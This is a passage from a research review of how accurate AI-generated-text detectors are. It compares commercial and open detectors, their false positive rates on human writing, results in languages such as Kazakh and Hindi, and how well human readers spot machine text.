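With plain prompts, the models of 2026 were no harder to detect than those of 2025. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that detection gets worse as models improve. Imitation is a more serious problem. When models imitated an author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% in science. The worst result was Pangram's on Gemini's scientific imitations, where it missed 16 of 33. Scientific prose may leave authors so little room for a personal style that a model's own style is less noticeable. In fiction, Pangram missed 1 of 99 imitations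 and GPTZero missed 2, so a model evidently keeps enough of its own habits to be detected even when it copies a novelist's style.

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled an imitation "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because no person had written any of the text. If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate falls from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still produce no false positives in a sample of 495 about one time in twenty, so 0.6% is the usual upper limit to quote for a result of 0 out of 495. In the university with 9,500 human-written essays, that rate would mean 57 false accusations. The limit assumes that the 495 passages are independent, which they aren't, because each author supplied five. If the detector tends to classify an author's five passages the same way, the sample is closer to 99 observations,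 and the upper limit is about 3%.

The 99 authors were also established writers: bloggers with a following, published short-story writers, and scientists. Their prose is polished and individual and has been online for years, so it is a poor stand-in for a first-year student's essay. Originality.ai's errors depended heavily on the kind of writing, with 16 of its 19 false positives in fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten.

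### Published prose and private essays

Tests on old published text may also be misleading because a detector's model may have been trained on that text. Detectors based on perplexity score memorised text as more machine-like, as Binoculars did with the US Constitution. A trained classifier can have the opposite bias, because its developers may have included the same text in its training data with the label "human". *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post, describes the worst case, a program that labels any text it has memorised from before ChatGPT as "human" and everything else as "AI". Such a program would have an excellent false positive rate in the tests described so far, but it would be useless to a teacher because it would label all new student writing as "AI".

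The best evidence that detectors do more than recognise text from the web comes from unpublished essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. The researchers treated every flag in the three rounds from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive, because those rounds closed before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. GPTZero called 0.1% to 0.3% of these essays AI-written with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram 0.0% to 0.1%. About half of these applicants came from universities abroad.

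An applicant who submits five essays has five chances of being falsely flagged, so the false-positive rate is higher per applicant than per essay. In the same data, GPTZero's rate per applicant reached 1.4% in 2022. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags has a larger effect, with Pangram then flagging 1.4% to 2.8% of the essays. An admissions office that used Pangram and treated "mixed" as grounds for suspicion would have wrongly suspected 11.9% of applicants in 2022, because each had at least one flagged essay.

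### What vendors claim

Vendors advertise accuracy of up to 99.6%, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes such claims as "largely unverified". Some of the claims can now be compared with independent figures, at least for false positives. The vendors' rates below are those Emi listed in March 2025, and the rates from the 2025 audit are for a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Vendor's claim | Jabarian and Imas | Epoch AI | Admissions essays, 2020–22 |
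|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0–0.1% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | not listed | 0.1% | 3.8% | not tested |

GPTZero's claim turns out to be cautious. Pangram's figure of 1 in 10,000 is harder to judge, because a tester would need about 30,000 human texts to put the upper limit at 0.01%, even if the detector made no errors. The admissions essays suggest a higher rate. On average, Pangram called at least one essay AI-written for 0.3% of the applicants from before ChatGPT. With five essays each, that is roughly one essay in 1,700, about six times the advertised rate. Emi gives 1 in 25,000 for academic essays in particular, so the gap there is wider. A rate of 1 in 1,700 is still low, and in the university's 9,500 human essays it would mean five or six false accusations instead of one.

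Vendors also test each other's detectors. Emi reports that Pangram's test of GPTZero found a false positive rate of 2.01%, twice the rate GPTZero claimed and well above all three independent figures. Buyers have good reason to disregard vendors' tests of their competitors.

Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 0.51% on academic writing, or about one human-written essay in 200. None of the three independent tests in the table covers it. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports on a February 2026 study in which Turnitin classified 61% of 192 texts correctly and Originality.ai 69%. Some of the texts were written by people and models together, and both tools struggled with those. These overall accuracy figures can't be compared with a false positive rate.

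### Detectors that anyone can inspect

The improvement since 2023 has come from a few commercial products. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) tested only free detectors with public code: 15 variants of six systems, plus several they trained themselves. They were especially interested in human writing where a false positive could do harm, and they chose three existing collections that were new to the detectors. These were 1,630 pieces of creative fiction, 5,000 persuasive essays by school students aged 11 to 17, and 5,000 profiles from the social network X, which averaged 26 words.

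No detector got more than 80% of these human texts right while also catching more than 80% of the machine texts in the main test sets. Binoculars wrongly flagged 10% of the stories, almost none of the student essays and 3% of the posts, but it caught only half of the machine texts. A version of DeTeCtive, a trained classifier, caught 83% of the machine texts but wrongly flagged 42% of the stories, 12% of the student essays and 68% of the posts. RADAR, another trained classifier, wrongly flagged essentially every post.

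These tools often looked excellent in their developers' own tests. Stowe and Patil found that nearly all of the 15 variants had an AUROC of at least 0.82 on their best test set, but every one was close to guessing (0.60 or below) on at least one other. A developer can therefore get almost any result by choosing the test set. Training on similar data helped within a collection, but the classifiers Stowe and Patil trained had some of the highest false positive rates on the new human texts, and one flagged 96% of the student essays.

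Detectors differ just as widely in accuracy outside the laboratory. The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, tested five detectors in 2026 for *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised the human texts, while other tools got every one wrong. A teacher who searches the web for a free detector could easily end up with a bad one, and someone falsely accused has no simple way to find out which kind the teacher used.

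### When a model only polished the text

All of these tests treat a text as either human-written or machine-generated. Students and researchers often combine the two, and the detectors' low false positive rates don't apply to these mixed texts.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a study by University of Notre Dame researchers, used 642 abstracts of English papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology to test two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. About half the abstracts came from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract, and separately wrote a new one from the body of the article. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions of those older abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Of the abstracts Gemini wrote from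 the article body, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

The researchers describe the rewriting as a stand-in for help that university guidelines allow, and conclude that detectors penalize honest editing. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and required at least some changes. A student who asks only for corrected grammar would get back text much closer to the original. Some rules also forbid such rewriting, so not every flag on a rewritten abstract is an error. But the student with the polished paragraph on "The Necklace" has a good chance of being flagged even though she may have followed all her school's rules.

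The two detectors also flagged 15% and 9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% of those in theology, but none of the theology abstracts from a decade earlier. The researchers concluded from the gap between disciplines that detectors treat them unevenly. Unrecorded use of AI by recent authors seems a likelier explanation, perhaps along with some change in how people write.

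Judging by the abstracts, schools probably couldn't protect light editing well by setting a strict cap, which Jabarian and Imas had suggested even though it would let more machine text through. When the Notre Dame researchers raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of rewritten recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85% to 80%, and the share that GPTZero flagged barely changed. Most texts score near either end of the scale, so moving the threshold around the middle changes few verdicts.

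Writing with a model can involve more than one round of rewriting. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write texts in an editor that recorded every keystroke, prompt and suggestion from the model. They kept 362 texts, averaging 459 words. In the co-written ones, authorship switched back and forth many times. One test counted a text as machine-generated if a model had supplied at least half of it. Pangram and GPTZero did far better on this test than eight open detectors, but they still flagged 15.5% and 11.5% of the texts below the halfway mark. Most of the texts below that mark had no machine wording at all, and other tests suggest that the two detectors rarely flag such writing. The flags therefore probably fell mainly on people who had taken some help, whose individual risk of being flagged would be well above 15%.

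Dycke and colleagues also tested a rule closer to what many universities have in mind, under which a model may polish sentences but not write them. Pangram wrongly flagged 60% of the sentences the rule allows and GPTZero 54%, although GPTZero's figure includes sentences on which it gave no verdict. Better training on finished texts can't easily fix this, because the rule is about what the writer asked the model to do, and the finished sentence often contains no trace of the request. Park and colleagues found that even revisions by professional human editors raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others.

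### Disguised text and the latest models

Some companies sell software that rewrites machine text to get it past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran their machine passages through one such product in 2025, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram never missed more than 5%. In 2026, the Notre Dame researchers used a different product on text from a newer model, and more than 96% of the rewritten texts got past both detectors. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, so some of the texts that got through may not have been usable. Even so, Pangram's 2025 result covers only one product at one time. Jabarian and Imas, who expected such changes, describe an arms race and recommend regular public audits like the stress tests that banks undergo.

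In the Notre Dame experiment, an author who had an abstract rewritten was many times more likely to be flagged than one who also disguised it. Detection rates measured on undisguised text therefore overstate what a detector will catch among people who know they are breaking a rule.

Evidence on models released since the summer of 2026 is thin and comes from companies with something to sell. *Still detectable* (2026), a sponsored article by the detection company StrikePlagiarism.com, reports that its software still detects text from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026. *Is GPTZero Accurate?*, by the marketing firm MPG ONE, reports an October test in which GPTZero flagged all 16 texts from Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and none of 12 human texts. Another MPG ONE page gives a much less favourable account, in which GPTZero caught 79% to 85% of clearly machine-written text and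 often classified output from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as human. The two results may be compatible, because a detector that misses one text in six would still catch 16 out of 16 about one time in twenty.

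## How accurate detectors are in other languages

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from English, so a school in Almaty or São Paulo can't assume that error rates measured on English text apply to its students' writing. In widely used languages, a detector trained on the language can be about as accurate as detectors are in English. In languages with less digital text, free downloadable detectors may do worse than guessing.

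### Eight widely used languages

In July 2026 Wu and colleagues published the largest multilingual comparison so far. Their benchmark, DetectRL-X, covers English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, French, Russian, Portuguese and German. For each language they collected 18,000 human texts from before 2022, divided equally between academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, general web pages and pages written to rank well in search engines. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max together wrote the same number of texts. Each model summarised a human text and wrote a new one from the summary, so that both texts had the same topic. The full collection has 3.46 million samples, but most are shortened, polished, paraphrased or damaged versions of these 288,000 texts.

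Wu and colleagues report the average of two F1 scores, one for machine text and one for human text. A detector's F1 score for machine text combines the share of machine texts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and is high only if both are high. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that never flags anything averages 33 out of 100, and one that flags every machine text and 1% of human texts averages 99.5.

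The table gives two scores for each test. The first uses the threshold that best separated human and machine text in the training data, and the second uses a threshold set to flag 1% of the human training texts. XLM-R and mDeBERTa are fine-tuned classifiers. The other three are statistical methods, including GECScore, which measures how much a model changes a text when correcting its grammar.

| Detector | Familiar data | New language | Paraphrased text |
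|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 100.0 / 99.5 | 96.6 / 88.4 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| mDeBERTa | 100.0 / 99.5 | 97.6 / 95.7 | 73.4 / 63.9 |
| GECScore | 83.2 / 61.7 | 78.4 / 65.6 | 38.0 / 33.6 |
| Binoculars | 75.9 / 59.8 | 73.7 / 60.5 | 53.5 / 41.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2 / 42.4 | 53.2 / 43.7 | 42.9 / 36.7 |

The classifiers make almost no errors on familiar data, meaning texts from the same sources, four models and prompts as the tens of thousands they were trained on. The statistical methods do far worse. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars scored 59.8, which means it caught about 30% of machine texts, and Fast-DetectGPT scored 42.4, which means it caught about 9%. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues generated the texts at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's word probabilities unchanged. These two methods work best when a generator favours likely words more strongly than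 that. Wu and colleagues also used a single threshold for all eight languages.

Detectors scored higher in some other languages than in English. With a threshold set separately for each language, Binoculars scored lowest on English (67) and highest on German (82). Wu and colleagues averaged four representative detectors and found the best results in Arabic and the worst in Russian, about five points apart. On full-length texts, they found no clear relationship between a language's grammatical complexity and how hard detection was, though they had expected complex grammar to make it harder. On very short texts, the detectors scored around 45 to 55 in Arabic, Russian and Chinese and 55 to 65 in the other languages, and the gap narrowed as the texts got longer.

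Paraphrasing lowered the classifiers' scores much more than a new language did. Wu and colleagues paraphrased machine texts in four ways, from replacing 15% of the tokens to translating the text into another language and back. For two of the methods, they trained models on pairs of machine and human texts. One of these models made the text even less predictable than human writing. The average log-probability per token was −1.8 for ordinary machine text, −2.2 for human text and −4.2 for that model's paraphrases. A detector that treats unpredictable text as human will confidently label such a paraphrase human, even if a reader would find it strange.

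### Taking a threshold across a border

A classifier trained in one language often works in another, and Wu and colleagues tested every combination of their eight languages. These are the scores for some of the pairs, again at the best threshold and at the 1% threshold, both set in the training language:

| Trained on → tested on | mDeBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| English → Portuguese | 99.6 / 99.4 | 99.3 / 99.3 |
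| English → Spanish | 98.6 / 98.1 | 96.6 / 81.4 |
| Spanish → Portuguese | 99.9 / 99.5 | 99.7 / 99.5 |
| Portuguese → Spanish | 98.7 / 96.2 | 98.6 / 86.7 |
| Arabic → Chinese | 98.2 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 62.5 |
| Russian → Portuguese | 99.6 / 99.5 | 99.7 / 99.5 |
| Russian → Spanish | 93.4 / 59.1 | 93.8 / 59.6 |

Similarity between languages explains little of how well a detector transfers from one to another. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, yet a classifier trained on Russian transferred almost perfectly to Portuguese and badly to Spanish. The mDeBERTa classifier trained on English scored at least 96.9 in all seven other languages at the 1% threshold, including Chinese and Arabic.

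In the Russian–Spanish result, mDeBERTa's scores imply that a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts wrongly flagged roughly two-thirds of the human Spanish texts. At that threshold, the classifier scored 99.5 on Russian, which is what a detector gets by catching every machine text and wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. The "best" threshold made fewer errors on Russian, so it must have been stricter. Loosening a threshold can only add flags, so the drop on Spanish from 93.4 at the "best" threshold to 59.1 at the 1% threshold must come from wrongly flagged human texts. The classifier could still separate human from machine Spanish quite well at the "best" threshold, so a school that set the threshold on Spanish texts could probably have avoided most of these false positives.

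Detectors scored slightly lower on new genres than on new languages. When Wu and colleagues trained on one genre and tested on others, XLM-R scored 85.0 at the 1% threshold and mDeBERTa 90.9, compared with 88.4 and 95.7 on new languages. A detector trained only on Spanish news may therefore do worse on Spanish essays than one trained on English essays, although they did not test this directly.

Detectors transfer to new languages much less well when they also have to recognise mixed text. In a second task, they had to distinguish human texts, machine texts and human texts that Qwen-Max had polished, expanded or condensed. On familiar data, mDeBERTa scored 96.8 at its best thresholds. In new languages it scored 76.3, and when trained on Chinese and tested on Spanish, it scored only 40.0. Giving every text the same label would score 16.7. The polished texts had an average log-probability of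 −1.83, the same as text written entirely by a model. For the polishing, Qwen-Max was prompted to rewrite the text in its own style, so these texts changed more than a student's essay would in a grammar check.

### Languages without a commercial detector

A university that teaches in one of the eight languages may still be unable to buy a detector for it. Turnitin's AI report covers English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Dutch, German and Turkish, according to support pages that Ozaman checked on 11 October 2026. It doesn't cover Chinese, French, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi. Turnitin gives no report for languages it doesn't cover, so students who write in them don't risk a false accusation based on one.

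GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram don't list Kazakh as a supported language. A company whose software Kazakh universities use sells Kazakh detection and advertises false positives "reduced to 1%". Ozaman did not test any commercial detector, so the only source for this figure is the company itself. Students in Kazakhstan have access to the same chatbots as everyone else, and ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of the country's chatbot traffic.

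Researchers have studied more languages than these companies support. MultiSocial, a 2025 benchmark of mostly short social media posts, covers 22 languages. A 2025 contest at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics, included 2,471 Kazakh test samples but no Kazakh training data. BLUFF, a 2026 benchmark, covers 58 low-resource languages, but its Kazakh texts are all human-written fact checks, so it can't provide a detection rate for Kazakh. DetectRL-X includes Arabic, French and Portuguese, which are spoken in parts of Africa, but neither it nor Turnitin's list includes Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Yoruba.

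### What free detectors do to Kazakh

If a teacher in Kazakhstan wants to check an essay, the obvious option is a free detector from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Ozaman tested five widely downloaded ones, all trained on English. The texts came from AINA-KK, a collection of 3,811 human passages that existed before ChatGPT and 5,597 passages that nine models wrote, continued, edited or translated. The human passages come from Wikipedia, news sites, general web pages and educational sites that publish student reports and essays. At the default threshold, the five detectors produced these results on the test passages:

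| Detector | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 70.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI (for GPT-2) | 11.8% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than machine ones. Its AUROC was 0.292, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so reversing its verdicts would give better results. HC3 had no false positives because it flagged nothing. If a university used Fakespot to check 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, the detector would flag about 2,400 human-written essays and fewer than 200 machine-written ones, so 93% of the flagged essays would be human-written. With TMR, the share would be 97%.

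A bad threshold can make a good detector look useless, so Ozaman also reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human-written Kazakh passages. None of the five detectors then caught more than 1.3% of machine passages, while four flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of the human test passages, so those four were more likely to flag human passages than machine ones. The detectors failed mainly because what they had learned from English text didn't help them with Kazakh.

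Ozaman also calibrated zero-shot detectors on Kazakh human text. Their false positive rates on new human passages stayed close to the intended level, between 0.6% and 1.4%, but they missed many machine-written passages. The best detector, Binoculars with two small Gemma 4 models from Google, caught 50.3% of machine passages. None of the 43 other combinations of statistic and scoring model that Ozaman computed caught more than 23.7%, and Binoculars with a pair of Llama models caught 3.6%.

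After finishing the collection, Ozaman, a native speaker, read a random sample of 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 to be valid examples of human Kazakh. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were website boilerplate or partly Russian. Of the 13 educational passages, only six were valid. A date before ChatGPT's release rules out text from ChatGPT but not machine translation, which is much older. Ozaman was the only judge and knew which class each passage was supposed to belong to.

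Defective passages don't explain the free detectors' results. TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages and Fakespot flagged nine, close to their rates on the whole collection. The audit matters more for the figures on student writing. Those passages were published on websites, some were compilations, and about half the small sample was defective, so Desklib's rate of 79.6% can't be taken as the exact risk for a student who hands in an essay in class.

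### Two alphabets and two local models

The classifiers that Ozaman trained on Kazakh did much better, but two features of Kazakh still caused them to fail. One is the writing system, which Kazakhstan is officially changing from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet. Ozaman converted human and machine passages to the 2021 version of the new alphabet and ran 20 detectors on them at calibrated thresholds. Seventeen caught at most 0.5% of the machine passages. The other three caught more, but also flagged 15% to 85% of the human ones.

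Changing only some of the letters in a text can help it evade detection. When Ozaman replaced 10% of the eligible Cyrillic letters in machine passages with their Latin look-alikes, the share of passages that the mDeBERTa classifier caught fell from 99.0% to 63.3%. A school couldn't simply treat such letters as evidence of cheating, because 5.2% of the human passages also contained them, usually a Latin *i* in place of the Kazakh one.

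The other difficulty is detecting text from Kazakhstan's own language models. At the 1% threshold, mDeBERTa caught at least 96.8% of the passages from every global model, including two Gemma models whose output it hadn't seen in training. It caught only 47.1% of those from KazLLM and 62.7% of those from Sherkala, two models adapted to Kazakh. A student who used a local model would therefore have been much more likely to go unnoticed than one who used Gemini.

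The local training may not be the cause. KazLLM and Sherkala are both small models derived from the same Llama model, and Ozaman ran both with a setting that discourages repetition, which could make text look less machine-like. The samples were also small, with 85 passages from KazLLM and 75 from Sherkala. The threshold adds even more uncertainty because it depends on a few unusual human passages. When Ozaman allowed for that, the plausible share of KazLLM passages caught ranged from 5% to 80%. At its default threshold, the classifier caught 86% of KazLLM passages but also flagged 7.6% of human ones.

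### Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

Detection research is recent even for Hindi, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. They collected 4,000 human texts in each language from academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews. GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the machine texts from four keywords taken from each human text. The researchers had first tried fixed prompts, but nearly all the Telugu academic texts produced that way began with almost the same sentence, which would have made detection too easy.

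Fine-tuned encoders did best when Devalla and colleagues tested detectors in Telugu, Hindi and Tamil. The larger version of XLM-R had an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all three languages on the kind of text it was trained on, while Binoculars reached 0.86 in Telugu, 0.76 in Hindi and 0.90 in Tamil. Binoculars did worst in Hindi, the largest of the three languages, so the amount of available text can't fully explain how well a detector works. A bigger classifier wasn't always better. One based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had F1 scores of 96 to 99 on familiar data but only 55 to 58 when the genre changed, while the much smaller XLM-R stayed above 95.

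Devalla and colleagues also edited the machine texts in seven ways, including misspellings, synonyms, extra spaces and translation into Chinese and back. They conclude that Hindi is the most vulnerable language. Binoculars and the larger XLM-R failed on the edited Hindi texts for different reasons. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.36, which means it usually ranked human texts as more machine-like than machine ones, so no threshold could have made it reliable. XLM-R had an F1 score of only 61, but its AUROC was still 0.99. It ranked nearly all machine texts above human ones, and failed because the threshold came from unedited data. If they had set the threshold using only human texts, for instance so that 1% of them were flagged, XLM-R would probably have caught most of the edited texts.

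Their results can't show how often a detector would flag a Hindi writer's own work as machine-generated, because AUROC and F1 don't give a false positive rate. Some of the texts labelled human may also be machine-generated. The Tamil ones all date from before 2022, but Devalla and colleagues say the Telugu ones come from contemporary online sources.

*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) describes a much larger collection, SHAKTI, for Hindi alone. It contains about a million human, machine and deliberately altered texts in four genres. The machine texts come from eight model families, including Sarvam, which an Indian company developed for Indian languages. A collection like this could help show whether local models are generally harder to detect or whether the Kazakh result was peculiar to two small models.

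### When a machine translated the text

The way a machine produced a text can matter as much as the language it is in. In the Kazakh tests, Ozaman used the same mDeBERTa classifier, at the same 1% threshold, on several kinds of text that a model had helped produce. The classifier flagged 98.8% of the passages that familiar models wrote from a prompt or continued from a human opening. It still flagged 82.5% when the human opening of about 50 words stayed in the passage. But it flagged only 7.7% of the human passages that a model had edited for errors and readability, and 7.9% of the passages that software had translated from Russian.

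Detection scores on CoAT, a large collection of Russian texts, also varied with the kind of text, from 0.621 for machine translations to 0.99 for freely generated text, where 1 is perfect. A single accuracy figure for Russian would therefore depend mostly on how many of the test texts were translations.

A translation keeps the original author's facts, examples and order of sentences, so a detector that relies on such features will classify it as human-written. The training data may also contribute, because earlier research that Ozaman cites found that much of the web text in low-resource languages is machine-translated. If some of that text is labeled "human" in the training data, as the audit suggests happened in Kazakh, a classifier learns to associate machine translation with human authorship.

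The student who had a model translate her paragraph on "The Necklace" from Spanish would therefore have a fair chance of getting it past a detector like this one. That would count as a missed detection under Amazon's publishing rules, but not for a teacher who only wants to know whether the ideas are the student's.

Agrahari and colleagues propose TRIDENT, a detector that uses a language model to translate a Hindi text into English and back, then measures how much the text has changed. Machine text tends to change less than human text, because the model replaces unusual wording with wording it is more likely to produce. They report that TRIDENT did better on Hindi than statistical methods and trained classifiers, and that it also worked in six other languages, although its accuracy depended heavily on which model did the translating. TRIDENT and mDeBERTa might give very different results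 on translated essays. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and a model translates it into Hindi, translating it into English and back may change little, and TRIDENT would then flag the essay.

### What calibration and more data can repair

Some of these failures are cheap to fix. Ozaman tried a series of repairs on the Kazakh mDeBERTa classifier, using only data already in the collection. The table shows the original classifier, two early repairs and the final detector, AINA-KK-Det:

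| Version | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine passages caught | 50-word machine excerpts caught | KazLLM passages caught | Latin-script machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 85.9% | not given |
| Threshold set on Kazakh human text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, after converting the script | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 99.0% |
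| Final detector | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 57.6% | 85.2% |

Setting the threshold on 391 human passages kept out of the classifier's training data cut false accusations from 76 to 8 per 1,000 texts, with almost no loss in ordinary detection. A short program can address the script problem by converting Latin-alphabet Kazakh back to Cyrillic and replacing the look-alike letters before the text goes to the detector. This worked nearly perfectly on text transliterated by a program, but people who type Kazakh in Latin letters often use informal spellings that Ozaman didn't test.

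With the new threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer short answers written by people, but it misses a third of short machine texts. Ozaman also shortened some of the training passages, so that the classifier would not treat brevity as a sign of machine writing, and set separate thresholds for different lengths. These changes reduced false positives on short texts in some versions of the classifier, but 50 words still provided less information than 200.

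The final detector flags a text if either the classifier or Binoculars flags it. Ozaman combined them because Binoculars caught some of the KazLLM and Sherkala passages that the classifier missed. Ozaman had to make both thresholds stricter to keep the overall false positive rate near 1%, and detection of text from the familiar global models fell from 98.8% to 85.2%. The gain on the two local models was small enough to be due to chance. Ozaman also chose this version after seeing the test results, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. On separate data, it flagged 1.5% of human passages. A university whose students mostly use ChatGPT or Gemini might be better off with the simpler version in the third row, although the tests included only smaller or open models related to those chatbots.

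Even for the simpler version, 391 passages are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. The estimate is 0.8%, with a margin of error from 0.1% to 3.7%. If 5% of essays were machine-written, 87% of this version's flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.8%, but only 58% at 3.7%. None of the 391 passages came from the educational sites, so the threshold was set without any student writing. Detection rates also depend partly on chance in training. Three classifiers that Ozaman trained identically caught between 89% and 99.8% of machine passages, and with one of the later changes to the training data the range was 32% to 99.7%. Ozaman averaged three classifiers for this reason, and a school that trained only one wouldn't know whether it had a strong or a weak one.

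More training data helps less reliably than a better threshold. When Ozaman added output from KazLLM and Sherkala to the training set, detection at the 1% threshold rose to 76.5% for KazLLM and 80.0% for Sherkala. But at the default threshold, the same classifier flagged 82.2% of 50-word human excerpts as machine-generated. Sherkala's passages in particular are short, so the classifier associated short texts with machines even more strongly. With the corrections for script and length added, detection fell to 41.2% for KazLLM and 44.0% for Sherkala, lower than before their output was added, and detection of the familiar global models dropped to 64.8%. Ozaman had only 216 training passages from the two models, and a larger, more varied set might work better.

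A new threshold also can't help where a detector's scores don't separate human from machine text, as with the five free detectors on Kazakh or Binoculars on edited Hindi. Those cases need a different detector, trained on the language or built on a model that performs well in it. A lower threshold would catch more translated and lightly edited text but would also flag more text that people wrote without help. To train a classifier on translated or lightly edited text, a developer would first have to decide how to label it.

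## How accurate human readers are

In experiments, most readers do little better than guessing when they try to identify machine-generated text. A few people who work with model output in their jobs can match the best software, but they are hard to identify in advance, and one of them can misjudge a new model's text almost every time. Still, a teacher who suspects an essay in Kazakh has to rely mostly on her own reading, because no commercial detector with independently measured error rates covers the language. So does anyone who wants to check a detector's score.

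### Judging one text, comparing two, and liking one better

A teacher reading the paragraph on "The Necklace" has to judge a single text. Many experiments set an easier task, in which the reader sees two texts on the same topic, knows that a person wrote exactly one of them, and has to pick that one. In other experiments, readers only choose the text they like better, which they can do without judging who wrote either. Accuracy on single texts isn't comparable to accuracy on pairs, because pairs are easier to judge even though guessing gets 50% on both.

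Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make such judgements, offers a way to convert one into the other. Suppose every text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is. For human texts the impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For machine texts they follow a curve of the same width with a higher average, *d*. If both kinds are equally common, the best threshold for a single text is halfway between the averages, and the reader is right with probability

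Φ(*d*/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With a pair, she compares the two impressions and takes the less machine-like text for the human one. The difference between them averages *d*, and its standard deviation is √2 because both impressions vary, so she is right with probability

Φ(*d*/√2).

This is always the higher of the two unless *d* is 0 and she is guessing.

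In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested 19 specialist readers in nine languages. For Kazakh, two readers picked the human text in 79.7% of pairs. Under an equal-variance signal-detection model, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% on single texts (Φ(0.83) ≈ 0.797, so *d* ≈ 1.17, and Φ(0.59) ≈ 0.72). Likewise, 99% on pairs corresponds to 95% on single texts.

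The 72% is an estimate and may be too high, because comparing two texts on the same topic cancels out whatever is odd about the topic, while a teacher with one essay has nothing to compare it with. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers did better on pairs in an experiment by Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) that used both pairs and single texts. Accuracy on pairs corresponds to a detector's AUROC, so the Kazakh readers' 79.7% is more comparable to an AUROC of 0.80 than to an accuracy of 80%.

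A teacher who judges texts one at a time, and is right about 72% of both human and machine texts, wrongly suspects 28% of honest students. Among the university's 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, she would flag 360 machine essays and 2,660 human ones. If she were cautious enough to wrongly flag only 1% of human essays, she would catch about 12% of the machine ones under the model.

### Untrained readers mostly guess

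Before ChatGPT, researchers had already found that readers became less accurate as models improved. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or machines. The workers were right 58% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 50% of the time when they came from GPT-3. The researchers also tested three kinds of brief training: written advice on which clues to use, labelled examples with explanations, and labelled pairs with explanations. Only the examples made a statistically significant difference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions in Amazon reviews, puts the accuracy after training at about 55%.

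In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles were written by a person or a machine. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Readers relied on features of the language rather than choosing at random, but some of those features were unrelated to whether a machine had written the text. Reading more carefully doesn't help someone who has a mistaken idea of what machine text looks like, and may only make them more certain.

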